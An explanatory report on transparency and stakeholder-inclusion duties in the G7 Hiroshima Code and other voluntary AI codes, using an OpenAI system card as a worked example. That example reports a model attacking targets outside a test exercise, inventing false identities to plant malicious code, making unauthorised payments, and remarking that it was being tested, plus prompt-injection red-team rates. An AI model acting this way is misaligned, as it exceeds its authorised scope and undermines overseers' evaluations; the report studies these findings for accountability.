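# Transparency and inclusion duties in voluntary codes of conduct for AI developers

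## What are voluntary codes of conduct for AI developers?

A voluntary code of conduct for AI developers is a published list of practices that a government, or a group of governments, asks companies building AI systems to follow. Ignoring the code is not itself illegal. Nearly all current codes date from 2023 or later. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that writes text on request, in November 2022, and governments soon faced a technology that had many millions of users but, in most countries, no statute written for it. Officials could finish a code in months, while laws take years.

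The main international example is the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Hiroshima Code). The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the European Union takes part in its meetings. The Code consists of 11 Actions, which range from guarding AI models against theft to funding safety research. Several concern what a developer tells the public, and a few touch on whether it listens to people outside the company, including those its systems affect.

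### Codes, principles, pledges and laws

People use the word "code" loosely for almost any document about responsible AI. It is useful to distinguish five kinds of document, because the same promise can mean much less in one kind than in another.

A principles document is a statement of values, usually addressed to governments and everyone else involved with AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019, and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, followed with a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Values such as transparency or fairness get a short passage each, and readers must work out how to act on them. It is hard to show that anyone has breached a principle, because principles rarely require a particular act.

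A code of conduct addresses a narrower audience than a set of principles and names specific acts. The G7's Hiroshima Process produced both, using the same 11 headings. The G7 (2023) issued the Guiding Principles for All AI Actors that December. It lists the headings without further detail, for anyone who makes, supplies or uses advanced AI, and adds a twelfth on digital literacy and responsible use. The Code of Conduct puts paragraphs of instructions for developers under each heading. The third heading, for instance, concerns public reporting on what a system can and cannot do, and the Code lists what such a report should contain. An outsider could check a company against that list, but a company that falls short risks embarrassment rather than a formal penalty.

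Company commitments differ in that they are promises by specific companies. Seven American companies made a set of them at the White House in July 2023, and groups of developers made others at international AI summits in Seoul in May 2024 and Delhi in February 2026. If a company breaks such a promise, critics can quote it back at the company, and a consumer-protection agency might, in principle, treat it as a deceptive claim. But much depends on the wording. The Italian government's *Trento AI Declaration* lists 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, alongside ministers from Japan, Italy and Canada. The participants agree that collaboration based on "common principles of transparency and responsibility" is essential, a statement so general that it is hard to see how a company could violate it.

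A reporting framework is a questionnaire in which an organisation publicly describes what it does about the practices in an existing code; it adds no new practices. The OECD has run one for the Hiroshima Code since February 2025. Organisations can give vague answers even to quite specific questions, and outsiders can see a failure only when a report is thin or missing.

A law covers everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it, and a regulator can demand documents and impose fines. The European Union's AI Act is the leading example for developers of general-purpose models. It also has a voluntary code attached, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which makes the distinction between law and voluntary code less clear. Developers do not have to sign the code, but those that do not sign must still meet the legal duties behind it and show in another way that they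 do.

People disagree about whether the lack of penalties makes the other instruments pointless. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group in Washington, told G7 leaders in June 2025 that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights" and urged them to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law. The same statement, which the group quotes in CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, also praises the first company reports as a meaningful step towards public accountability. These positions are compatible because a code without penalties can still give legislators and critics information they would otherwise lack, provided companies supply it.

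### The Hiroshima Process, 2023 to 2024

The process began at the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. The leaders saw a need to "immediately take stock" of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or music) and told their ministers to set up a working group, according to Gulf Today's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023). That same week, the head of OpenAI told US lawmakers that regulating AI was essential. The G7 leaders gave a more modest instruction, asking ministers to hold discussions by the end of the year.

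On 7 September the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) met online and endorsed an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI, which OECD staff had based on the working group's contributions. The Code followed on 30 October, less than six months after the summit. In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the G7 leaders welcomed the Code and a set of guiding principles for developers, and called on developers to commit to applying the Code. They also ordered a wider policy framework by the end of the year. Two days later the United Kingdom opened its AI Safety Summit.

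The G7 ministers delivered the framework on 1 December. It has four parts: the OECD report, the guiding principles, the Code, and a programme of joint projects, such as work on labels for AI-generated content. Only the projects and the version of the principles for all AI actors were new; the rest was already public. In their statement, the ministers called the package the first successful international framework of its kind and, more reasonably, took it as proof that democracies can act quickly. They also planned a website listing the organisations that commit to the Code, and repeated the Code's promise to propose ways of monitoring whether those organisations apply it.

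Italy held the G7 presidency in 2024 and hosted the ministers in Verona and Trento that March. In the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024), usually called the Trento Declaration (not to be confused with the looser pledge by companies and ministers described above), the ministers committed to developing the monitoring mechanisms with the OECD's support. An annex, the G7's *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)*, gives two reasons for monitoring, which are accountability and understanding "the impact and effectiveness of the Code of Conduct". The second reason suggests that the ministers did not assume the code would be effective.

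The same annex limits the monitoring to organisations that commit "on a voluntary basis", so a developer that never commits is not monitored. The task had changed by June 2024, when G7 leaders meeting in Apulia welcomed work on a "reporting framework". The G7 settled the framework's final form that December, according to the chronology in *News & Updates* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Companies describe their own conduct under a reporting framework, whereas monitoring is normally done by someone else.

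In May 2024, Japan's prime minister, Kishida Fumio, launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group at an OECD ministerial meeting, with more than 49 countries and regions as members, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*. Kenya, Nigeria, Brunei, Israel, Cambodia and Viet Nam joined later that year. Membership had reached 57 countries and one region by October 2025, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025). In its March 2026 action plan, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) counted 66 countries and regions, plus 38 companies and other organisations in an associated Partners' Community.

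Those numbers measure diplomatic reach. A country joins by supporting "the spirit" of the process, and its membership does not bind developers on its territory. The action plan consists largely of voluntary workshops, training courses and shared web pages.

### Whom the Hiroshima Code addresses

The G7 wrote the Code for organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems", a category that includes "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". (A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that its developer or others can adapt to many tasks.) The Code's definition of "advanced" is circular and sets no threshold for computing power, number of users or measured ability, so developers have to decide for themselves whether their systems qualify. Private companies are the obvious audience, but universities, civil society groups and public bodies may also endorse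 the Code. It covers a system's whole life, from design to use.

Developers are to follow the Actions in line with a "risk-based approach", meaning that effort should increase with risk. A company whose model could help someone design a biological weapon ought to test and document more than a company whose model summarises meetings. Few people object to this principle, and a uniform rule would be either too demanding for the second company or too lax for the first. But developers also estimate the risk themselves, so a firm that judges its system to be low-risk can do little and still regard itself as following the Code.

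The wording also gives organisations discretion. They "should" do some things, "commit to" others, and "are encouraged to" do still others. The word "must" occurs once in the document, in a sentence about states' obligations under human rights law. The firmest passage for developers is a general statement in the preamble that systems are "not acceptable" if they undermine democratic values, seriously harm individuals or communities, facilitate terrorism, or pose substantial risks to safety and human rights.

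The Code is this loose partly because the G7 meant it as a stopgap. The G7 asked organisations to follow the Actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", and left each jurisdiction free to apply them in its own way. It also described the Code as a living document, open to revision after further consultation.

### Transparency duties and inclusion duties

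A transparency duty is a request in a code that a developer disclose information about its systems, tests, risks, data or policies. An inclusion duty is a request that a developer hear, consult or work with people outside the company, above all the people its systems affect. "Duty" is used here as shorthand for these requests, although nobody can enforce them.

Affected people are those whose lives an AI system influences, whether or not they use it. For example, a landlord might screen rental applications with software built on a large AI model. The landlord is the user. The applicants don't use the software and may not know it exists, but they can be denied a home because of it. Officials prefer the word "stakeholder", which is far broader and includes anyone with an interest in the system, such as governments, the landlord, the software company's competitors and academics who study housing.

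"Inclusion" needs similar care, because the G7's statements mostly don't use it to mean a duty on developers. When the G7 leaders wrote of "achieving digital inclusion" in October 2023, they meant spreading the benefits of AI to developing and emerging economies. They also told ministers to consult governments, academia, civil society and the private sector on the policy framework, which is inclusion in drafting policy. Neither passage obliges developers to listen to people affected by their systems, such as a rejected tenant.

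Developers can include people to very different extents, and a single word hides the differences. Five degrees cover most of the range, with the rental applicants as the example:

1. Being informed. Applicants can find out that a model helped to assess them, and what kinds of mistake it tends to make.
2. Being able to report a problem. An applicant whom the model has confused with somebody else has a place to complain, and a person at the company reads the complaint.
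3. Being consulted. The developer asks tenants or their organisations for their views, ideally before release, and remains free to disregard them.
4. Helping to set priorities. Tenants influence what the developer works on, for example which errors it tests for first or which it spends money on fixing.
5. Sharing in decisions. Tenants or their representatives have a vote, or some other agreed power, over a choice such as whether to sell the model for screening at all.

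The first degree overlaps with transparency, but publishing information is not enough to reach it. A technical report does not inform applicants who never see it or cannot understand it. The largest jump is probably from the fourth degree to the fifth, where the developer first gives up some of its final say over decisions.

The scale ranks how much power people have, which can differ from how much they benefit. A complaints desk that corrects a false record within a day may help an applicant more than a long consultation whose results nobody reads. A company can also offer a higher degree of power without offering the lower ones. For example, it could give a tenants' group a seat on an advisory board and still offer individual applicants no way to complain.

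### The main codes

The table lists the G7's Hiroshima Code alongside the other main voluntary instruments for developers, including company commitments. Canada's national code for generative AI came out in September 2023, a month before the Hiroshima Code. The summit dates and hosts given for the two summit pledges come from *AI Diplomacy*, by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| Date | Code | Author | Addressee |
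|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary AI commitments | US government with seven companies | Leading US AI companies |
| September 2023 | Canada's voluntary code on advanced generative AI | Canadian government | Developers and managers of generative AI systems |
| October 2023 | Hiroshima Code | G7 | Organisations developing advanced AI systems |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | UK and South Korean governments with companies, at the Seoul summit | Developers of the most capable models |
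| July 2025 | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Independent experts convened by the European Commission | Providers of general-purpose AI models in the EU |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments | Indian government with companies, at the Delhi summit | Developers of the most capable models |

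## What does the Hiroshima Code ask developers to publish?

Five of the Code's 11 Actions contain transparency duties. Action 3 is central because it alone calls for a public report on each important new system. Action 4 covers warnings about risks and incidents, Action 5 covers a company's own policies, Action 7 covers labels on AI-generated content, and Action 11 covers the data behind a model.

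### Action 3: reports on new systems

Under Action 3, developers should publish transparency reports with "meaningful information" for "all new significant releases" of advanced AI systems. The G7 lists four kinds of content:

1. Details of the evaluations (tests) that the developer ran for risks to safety, security, society and human rights.
2. What the system can do, and any significant limits on its performance that affect what people should use it for.
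3. A discussion of the system's effects and risks, such as harmful bias, discrimination, threats to privacy and effects on fairness.
4. The results of red-teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm, to judge whether it is fit to leave development.

The evaluations and the discussion of effects overlap, since a developer could report a bias test under either heading. But a table of bias scores only reports the evaluation. To discuss effects, the developer must explain what the scores mean for people such as rental applicants whom a landlord screens with the model.

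The words "for example" introduce the list, so a developer can leave out one of the four items and still argue that it has followed Action 3. It would probably most want to leave out information that embarrasses it.

Developers should also keep the reports up to date and back them with technical documentation. The reports should be clear enough for users and deployers (organisations that use the system in their own services) to interpret the system's output and use it properly. The Code does not ask developers to make the reports clear to other people affected by the system, so the landlord should be able to understand the report, but it need not be written for the applicants to understand.

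The closest existing document to such a report is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, limits, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a recent and very long example.

### Warnings, policies, labels and data

Action 4 asks developers to share evaluation reports and information about security and safety risks, dangerous capabilities (intended or not) and attempts to get round safeguards. This information could keep one company's problem from recurring at another. The main recipients are other developers, governments, civil society and academics. Developers should also work with other organisations to report "relevant information" to the public, and should share information with public authorities "as appropriate". This allows developers to give different audiences different information. A company that found its model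 could help someone make a nerve agent might reasonably tell other developers and a government everything, and the public much less.

The heading of Action 4 mentions "reporting of incidents", yet the word "incident" does not occur in the paragraphs beneath it. The G7 neither defines an incident nor sets a time limit for reporting one. Companies do sometimes publish accounts anyway. In the Astra card, OpenAI refers to its own technical report on an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which earlier OpenAI models had misbehaved while attempting hard cybersecurity problems. (Action 2 deals with reports that travel the other way, from outsiders to the developer.)

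Action 5 covers policies rather than findings. Developers "are expected to" establish and disclose their governance policies and the internal arrangements for carrying them out. "Are expected to" appears nowhere else in the Code and sounds slightly firmer than "should". Developers should also disclose privacy policies covering personal data, users' prompts and the system's outputs, but only "where appropriate". The Code doesn't specify who should receive these disclosures. "Disclose" most naturally means "publish", though a company that showed its policy only to large customers could claim to have disclosed it.

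OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a typical document of this kind, with chapters on security, reporting, advice from external experts and who in the company is responsible for managing risk. Policies like this are useful mainly alongside a system card, because the policy sets out what the company intends to do with all its models and a reader can check the card to see whether it did so with a particular one.

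Action 7 asks developers to mark AI-generated content where technically feasible, for example with a watermark (a signal embedded in the content that software can detect). The mark should identify the model or service but need not identify the person who used it. Developers should also "endeavor" to build tools that let users check whether a piece of content came from the developer's system. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists the credentials of C2PA, an industry standard for attaching a record of origin to a file, as the company's step in this direction.

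The other duty is to use labels or disclaimers to let people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The G7 only "encouraged" developers to do this, "where possible and appropriate". The weak wording is odd, because a line of text above a chat window is far easier to produce than a watermark that survives editing. Perhaps the drafters had in mind that the chat window often belongs to another business, which has built a customer-service bot on the developer's model. Both duties are owed to "users", which is a poor fit for labels on content, because the person who most needs the label is often someone who sees a fake photograph and has never used the program that made it.

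Action 11, on data, has the weakest wording of the five. The G7 encourages developers to manage the quality of training data to reduce harmful bias, and suggests that suitable measures "could include transparency", privacy-preserving training methods "and/or" tests that check for leaks of confidential data. A developer can therefore follow this wording by running the tests, without telling anyone what it trained on. The same Action encourages respect for copyright, but a novelist can hardly find out whether a developer respected her copyright if it does not disclose its sources.

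Developers have used this freedom to describe their training data in different levels of detail, and Action 11 accommodates the three descriptions below equally well. In section 2 of the Astra card, OpenAI describes the training data in a single sentence, saying that the datasets were "diverse" and that it filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. For two earlier models, it had named broad sources, such as the public internet, partners and users. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* by CRFM, a research centre at Stanford University, still gave that description a zero for data acquisition methods. CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives a one on the same indicator to Anthropic, which had described its web crawler, its paid contractors and its use of data from users who opt in.

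### Who receives the information, when, and how firmly

The table breaks the five Actions into separate duties. "No date" means that the Code gives neither a deadline nor an event from which to count one.

| Action | What the developer discloses | Recipient | When | Key wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Report on a system's abilities, limits, risks and tests | Public, in terms clear to deployers and users | For each "significant" release, with later updates | "should" |
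| 4 | Risks, dangerous capabilities, attempts to defeat safeguards | Other developers, governments, civil society, academics | No date | "work towards", "as appropriate" |
| 4 | Relevant safety information | Public | No date | "should collaborate" |
| 4 | The same information | Public authorities | No date | "should", "as appropriate" |
| 5 | Governance policies and how the company applies them | Not named | No date, but regular updates to risk policies | "are expected to" |
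| 5 | Privacy policies | Not named | No date | "where appropriate" |
| 7 | Marks of origin on AI-generated content | Users | No date | "where technically feasible" |
| 7 | Tools for checking where content came from | Users | No date | "should also endeavor" |
| 7 | Notice that a person is dealing with AI | Users | No date | "are further encouraged" |
| 11 | Information about data | Not named | No date | "could include" |

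The last column does not contain the verb "commit", the strongest the G7 uses for developers. A company that endorses a text reading "organizations commit to" makes a promise in its own name, while "should" expresses only the governments' view of good practice. The Code contains commitments on assessing risks (Action 1), security (Action 6) and safety research (Action 8), but none in the five Actions on disclosure. The governments were readier to write promises about doing safety work than about disclosing it, although the commitments can be loose too. In Action 1, for example, developers promise to "devote attention" to certain risks "as appropriate", and to work with others on assessing those risks and adopting measures against them.

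### What the wording leaves open

The Code does not define a "significant" release, so each developer decides which releases qualify. OpenAI's practice has varied. It published a full system card for Astra on the day of the model's release, 3 September 2026. On 22 September it covered two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in an appendix to that card, and on 29 September it added another appendix for "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI had covered GPT-5.2 in a supplement to existing documents, *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), saying that its approach to safety was largely the same as before.

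Each of these choices is defensible. But Action 3 refers to releases of AI *systems*, and an agent that works all day on someone's behalf can pose risks that the same model does not pose in a chat window. The Code leaves the company selling such a product to decide whether it warrants its own report.

The code is equally vague about timing. Developers should publish a report "for" each release, which could mean before it, on the day, or two months later, when many people already depend on the system. The duty also begins only with a release, although companies use their models internally first. In section 3 of the card, OpenAI describes the encryption, monitoring and restrictions it applied to Astra internally after concluding that the model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A developer could use such a model internally for a year without having to publish anything under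 Action 3.

The Code also prescribes no format, length or set of tests, which makes reports hard to compare. OpenAI warns (section 4.1.1) that readers should generally not compare its latest safety scores even with those in its own earlier cards, because its policies, test questions and grading methods change.

The qualifiers "as appropriate", "where appropriate" and "where feasible" recur throughout these Actions, and the developer decides what is appropriate. One sentence of Action 3 contains the phrase "as appropriate as", apparently by mistake, so it is unclear whether the qualifier limits the whole duty to update reports or only the technical documentation.

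Action 4 ends with the instruction that reporting "should safeguard intellectual property rights". Few would object to a company keeping its source code private, but the G7 gives no rule for cases in which information about a danger to the public is also a trade secret. A company could class unflattering test results as proprietary.

### Is the looseness justified?

One defence of making everything optional is that the organisations are so different, but the OECD weakened this defence when it revised the reporting framework in May. Its list of organisations that have filed Hiroshima reports includes OpenAI and Microsoft, but also RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Fayston Preparatory School in Korea. A school cannot publish red-teaming results for a model that it did not build. The OECD (2026) accepted this point in its revision, and now separates model developers, application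 developers and deployers so that each can concentrate on the questions relevant to its role. If drafters can write different questions for different roles, they don't need to make everything optional.

Another defence of leaving the details open is that AI changes quickly, so a detailed template from 2023 would have aged badly. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports on whether its agents contact other agents without permission (section 8.5), a topic that few drafters would have thought to list three years earlier. It has also dropped some older tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models score too well for the results to be informative (section 5.2). This is a good reason not to name particular tests in a code, but a weaker reason to leave subjects such as bias or human rights optional, since they will not go out of date.

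Security is the most convincing reason to withhold some details, but it seldom justifies withholding a whole topic. A full account of how testers defeated a model's safeguards would help people who want to do the same. Publishing a test can also ruin it, because later models may learn the answers in training. OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote 60 questions on the practical obstacles to making a biological weapon. OpenAI has kept the questions private (section 10.1.1.1.3), but it published Astra's score, which was 63%, or 90% when refusals count as correct answers, along with the 80% it uses as an expert baseline.

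Readers cannot tell why a report leaves something out. If a report contains nothing on human rights, the developer may have found no risk, not looked, or looked and disliked what it found, and the Code's present wording does not require it to say which. A rule that developers must address each of the four items, even if only to state that they ran no test and why, would take little effort to follow and would not put any secrets at risk.

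A summary by UDLAP, a Mexican university, lists recommendations for future rounds of the reporting framework, including more structured guidance and tighter instructions for open-ended questions. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, version 2.0 of the framework combines tick-boxes with free text in several questions to make practices easier to compare. The new format helps with the questionnaire, but it doesn't change Action 3 or the reports on individual systems.

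The burden is not very large for companies that sell in Europe, because they have to gather much of the material anyway, though publishing it remains voluntary. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, CeSIA found that 80% of the questions refer to requirements that the EU rules also cover, and that 58% of those align strongly or partly.

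### A worked example: the GPT-6 Astra card

The OECD published Hiroshima reports from OpenAI in April 2025 and October 2026, and the Astra card came out in between. The card is therefore a fair test of Action 3, though a demanding one, since few organisations publish as much.

OpenAI maintains the card well. The card opens with a dated change log, where OpenAI admits, for example, that a misconfigured test produced wrong health scores and says it has corrected them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 has a similar log.

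Red-teaming results are the card's strongest part. Gray Swan, a security testing firm, tried 1,810 attacks in which text from an outside source, such as a web page, carries hidden instructions for the model. OpenAI reports an estimated success rate of 8.5% against Astra with 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27% against its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol (section 5.2). The company also publishes unfavourable findings. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident (section 8.8). In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked targets outside the exercise, in some cases inventing false identities to get malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out the internet, it still attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Another outside tester, Apollo Research,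 had three days with the model and warned that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way, partly because Astra often remarked that it was being tested (section 8.8.1).

OpenAI reports its safety and security evaluations in enough detail for an expert to dispute them. For a set of 322 virology questions, it explains who wrote them and how it marks the answers, and it gives both the expert score it uses as a threshold (31%) and Astra's score (about 56%) (section 10.1.1.1.1). In simulated office work, before OpenAI added instructions on when to ask permission, Astra caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised payments in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol (section 8.4). Some tests address risks to society or to particular groups, including tests of long conversations about self-harm and emotional reliance (section 6.2) and of safeguards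 for teenagers (section 4.1.2). Action 3 mentions human rights by name, but none of the headings in the first nine sections does.

OpenAI is clearer about what Astra can do than about its limitations and appropriate uses. It states in section 1 that Astra can, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In section 6, Astra scores 64.7 points on a test of health tasks for clinicians, up from 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a hospital could not tell from that section which tasks the model is fit to perform. Section 7 reports that Astra makes fewer factual errors than its predecessor, based on conversations that users had already flagged as containing mistakes. OpenAI rightly cautions that these rates do not describe ordinary use, so readers still don't know how often Astra makes errors in ordinary use.

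Action 3 also calls for clarity, and OpenAI helps by publishing a short safety overview alongside the card. Most of the overview is readable, but a deployer without some knowledge of economics may not understand "Pareto improvement" in the seventh point, which means that the model improved in one respect without getting worse in another.

The card falls furthest short in its discussion of bias, discrimination, privacy and fairness, at least in its first nine sections. None of those sections is devoted to bias or fairness, and privacy comes up only in a sentence on filtering training data and in a count of how often the model leaked data during office tasks (4.5% with the permission instructions in place). Yet in its 2025 Hiroshima report, OpenAI listed "differential performance across user groups" among the risks to which it pays particular attention, and differences between demographic groups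 among the things it measures. A firm that sells tenant-screening software would want those numbers. Anthropic, in the summary of its card for Claude Sonnet 5, at least reports that the model performs about as well as earlier ones on "bias and integrity". OpenAI could correctly reply that the wording of Action 3 of the Code gives bias only as an example.

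## What does the Hiroshima Code ask about the people AI affects?

The Hiroshima Code contains far less about listening to people than about publishing information. None of its 11 Actions is devoted to listening. The relevant clauses, in the preamble and Actions 1, 2 and 9, cover reports of faults after a release and joint work on worthwhile projects. A developer can follow every Action without asking affected people about a system's risks.

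The Code can be read more generously, because its preamble also refers to two older standards for business conduct, one from the United Nations and one from the OECD, and both contain the duties that the Actions lack.

### Consultation in the preamble and Action 1

In the preamble, the G7 calls on organisations to follow the Actions "in consultation with other relevant stakeholders". This is the broadest inclusion duty in the document, since it applies to every Action, but it has very little content. The G7 leaves open whom to consult, about what, and whether to do so before or after a decision. A company whose model screens rental applications could consult the landlords who pay for the service and nobody else. (The preamble also promises "inclusive multistakeholder consultations" on revising the Code, but there the governments do the consulting.)

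Action 1 deals with finding and reducing risks. Many of the risks it lists affect people outside the company, including harmful bias, discrimination, threats to human rights, and chain reactions that could harm a whole city or community. But a developer can assess risks to people without involving them. For example, it might run thousands of invented rental applications through a model, find that the model gives lower scores to applicants with foreign names, and fix the fault without speaking to a single tenant. That would be useful, but it would miss whatever the engineers did not think to test, such as how the model treats a gap in someone's rental history after a stay in a women's refuge.

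Two phrases in Action 1 come closer to involving outsiders. The first is "independent external testing", which a developer can satisfy by hiring specialists. The word "diverse" in the same sentence describes the testing measures, not the testers. In the second, organisations "commit to work in collaboration with relevant actors across sectors" on assessing and reducing the listed risks. This commitment is probably the best argument within the Actions for consulting affected people, since the other inclusion clauses only recommend or encourage. However, the developer chooses the relevant actors, and could pick a cloud provider or a ministry rather than a tenants' union.

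### Reporting problems under Action 2

Action 2 covers the period after release. The G7 encourages developers to "consider" making it easier for users and third parties to find and report "issues and vulnerabilities", for example by paying bounties to outsiders who report flaws. It also encourages developers to keep records of reported incidents and reduce the risks those incidents reveal. The most inclusive provision is that channels for reporting vulnerabilities should be open, "where appropriate", to "a diverse set of stakeholders".

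The Code's examples of ways to encourage people to report problems (bounties, contests and prizes) suit security researchers, who can show exactly how they made a system fail. They are less suited to a rental applicant who knows only that the landlord said no and so can't show that a system failed.

Action 2 also treats a report mainly as information for the developer. If the tenant manages to report that the model confused her with somebody else, the developer should record the incident and reduce the risk of a repeat, which helps future applicants. But the Action does not oblige the developer to reply to her or to help correct the decision about her home.

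### Community groups and digital literacy under Action 9

The G7 mentions community groups as partners only in Action 9. Developers "should work with civil society and community groups to identify priority challenges" and to develop solutions. This is a fairly high degree of inclusion, since the groups help set priorities rather than only comment on a finished plan.

Action 9 has limited value for the people AI affects because it concerns using AI on "the world's greatest challenges", of which the G7 names the climate crisis, global health and education, and supporting the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. A tenants' group could help a developer choose a project on affordable housing, but Action 9 gives it no role in examining the screening model its members encounter every time they look for a flat. Joint projects can build relationships through which people later raise worries about risk,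 but a company is likely to pick partners who want to work with it, and they may not be the people its products harm.

The same Action asks developers to support digital literacy so that people can benefit from AI and "individuals and communities" can better understand its limitations and impact. This teaches people about the technology in general, so a course on how language models work might help a tenant ask better questions, but she would not learn from it that a model had scored her application.

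### Where the clauses fall on the scale

The table places each clause on the five degrees of inclusion set out earlier.

| Provision | Who takes part | Subject | Closest degree | Key wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble | "Relevant stakeholders" | How to follow the Actions | Being consulted | "call on" |
| Action 1 | "Relevant actors across sectors" | Assessing and reducing risks | Being consulted, if the developer chooses affected people | "commit" |
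| Action 2 | Users, third parties, "diverse" stakeholders | Faults found after release | Being able to report a problem | "encouraged to consider", "where appropriate" |
| Action 9 | The public, including students and workers | AI in general | Being informed | "should" |
| Action 9 | Civil society and community groups | Choice of beneficial projects | Helping to set priorities | "should" |

No clause in the Hiroshima Code gives affected people a share in decisions, which is the highest degree of inclusion. This is unsurprising in a voluntary code for private companies. The more important gap is that the code names community groups only in connection with socially beneficial projects. On risk, it lets the developer decide who counts as relevant.

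The Actions therefore give developers no duty to consult affected people about a system's risks before releasing it, or to give them a way to complain and receive an answer. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, propose adding "effective stakeholder engagement mechanisms" and "specific redress mechanisms for AI harms" to the Code. Their article is otherwise sympathetic to the Code, which they think fits well with G7 members' national rules. *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* reports that the EU's AI Act and British policy have drawn similar criticism over redress.

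### What the UN Guiding Principles add

The more generous reading depends on one sentence in the preamble. After reminding states of their legal obligations, the G7 adds that private sector activities "should be in line with international frameworks such as" the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. If that sentence makes the content of both documents part of the Code, the gap largely disappears.

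The 31 UN Guiding Principles date from 2011. Each has a commentary, and together they cover the duties of states, the responsibilities of companies, and remedies for people whom business has harmed. The United Nations applies the company principles to businesses of every size and industry but treats them as separate from legal liability. Like the Code, they mostly use the word "should".

Under Principle 18, a company should assess its actual and potential effects on human rights through a process that includes "meaningful consultation with potentially affected groups and other relevant stakeholders". The Code's preamble also refers to "other relevant stakeholders", but it does not mention "potentially affected groups".

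The United Nations commentary supplies most of the detail that the Code leaves out. Under it, companies should repeat the assessment at intervals, including before major decisions such as a product launch. They should consult people directly, in a way that allows for language and other barriers. If they cannot, they should consider alternatives such as consulting independent experts and human rights defenders. They should also pay special attention to groups at greater risk of marginalisation. However, the principle allows the amount of consultation to depend on the company's size and on the kind and location of its work.

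Under Principle 29, companies should set up or join grievance mechanisms for "individuals and communities who may be adversely impacted". These mechanisms are routine processes for raising complaints and seeking a remedy, and a complainant need not allege a human rights abuse to use them. According to the commentary, they help a company learn about problems it has missed and correct harm before it grows. Action 2 of the Code serves only the first purpose well.

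A company could set up a complaints process and ignore the complaints, so Principle 31 lists eight tests of whether a mechanism works. It should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable, transparent and compatible with human rights, and the company should learn from the complaints. Mechanisms that companies help to run should also be based on dialogue with the people they serve.

A complaints mechanism counts as predictable if people know the procedure and roughly how long each stage will take. It is equitable if complainants can get the information and advice they need to argue their case against a company that has far more of both. The requirement for dialogue is the most demanding, because the United Nations holds that a company cannot legitimately decide the outcome of a complaint against itself alone. The two sides should look for an agreed solution, and if a ruling is needed,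 an independent third party should make it. This comes close to shared decision-making, though only about the complaint.

Under Principle 22, a company that caused or contributed to harm should help to put it right. A company whose product is linked to harm only through a customer need not provide the remedy itself, but should use any influence it has over that customer. The developer of a general model could therefore argue, sometimes correctly, that the landlord or the landlord's software supplier owes the tenant a remedy.

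Under Principle 30, joint initiatives that set human rights standards, including through codes of conduct, should ensure that affected people can complain when members break their commitments. According to the commentary, an initiative without such a channel risks losing legitimacy. The Hiroshima Code provides no complaint channel. Its defenders could answer that the principle covers initiatives by industry and mixed groups, whereas governments wrote this code.

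### What the OECD Guidelines add

The OECD (2023) describes its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct as recommendations from governments to companies. They cover more topics than the UN Principles, including bribery, tax and the environment, and follow the UN text closely on human rights. The OECD revised them in June 2023, four months before the G7 issued the Code. According to Lichuma, writing for the civil society network OECD Watch, the revision made many changes to the guidance on how companies should engage with stakeholders, especially vulnerable ones.

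In its commentaries on the revised text, the OECD (2023) says that meaningful engagement should be continuing and two-way, with both sides acting in good faith and the company responding to what it hears. It should also be timely, accessible and safe. Because a company's critics can face lawsuits, smears or surveillance, the OECD asks companies to refrain from reprisals and take steps to prevent them. Companies may give priority to the people they affect most severely. The OECD also endorses company grievance mechanisms and sets nearly the same criteria for them as the UN does.

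Unlike the UN Principles, the Guidelines are backed by National Contact Points, offices that each participating government runs to promote the Guidelines and handle complaints. The OECD explains that any person or organisation can bring a case there against a multinational company. The office offers mediation or a similar procedure and must issue a final statement, which can include recommendations. Because it relies on the parties' consent, it cannot compel a company to act, though it can embarrass one. Still, it gives affected people an official outside the company to complain to, which the Hiroshima Code does not.

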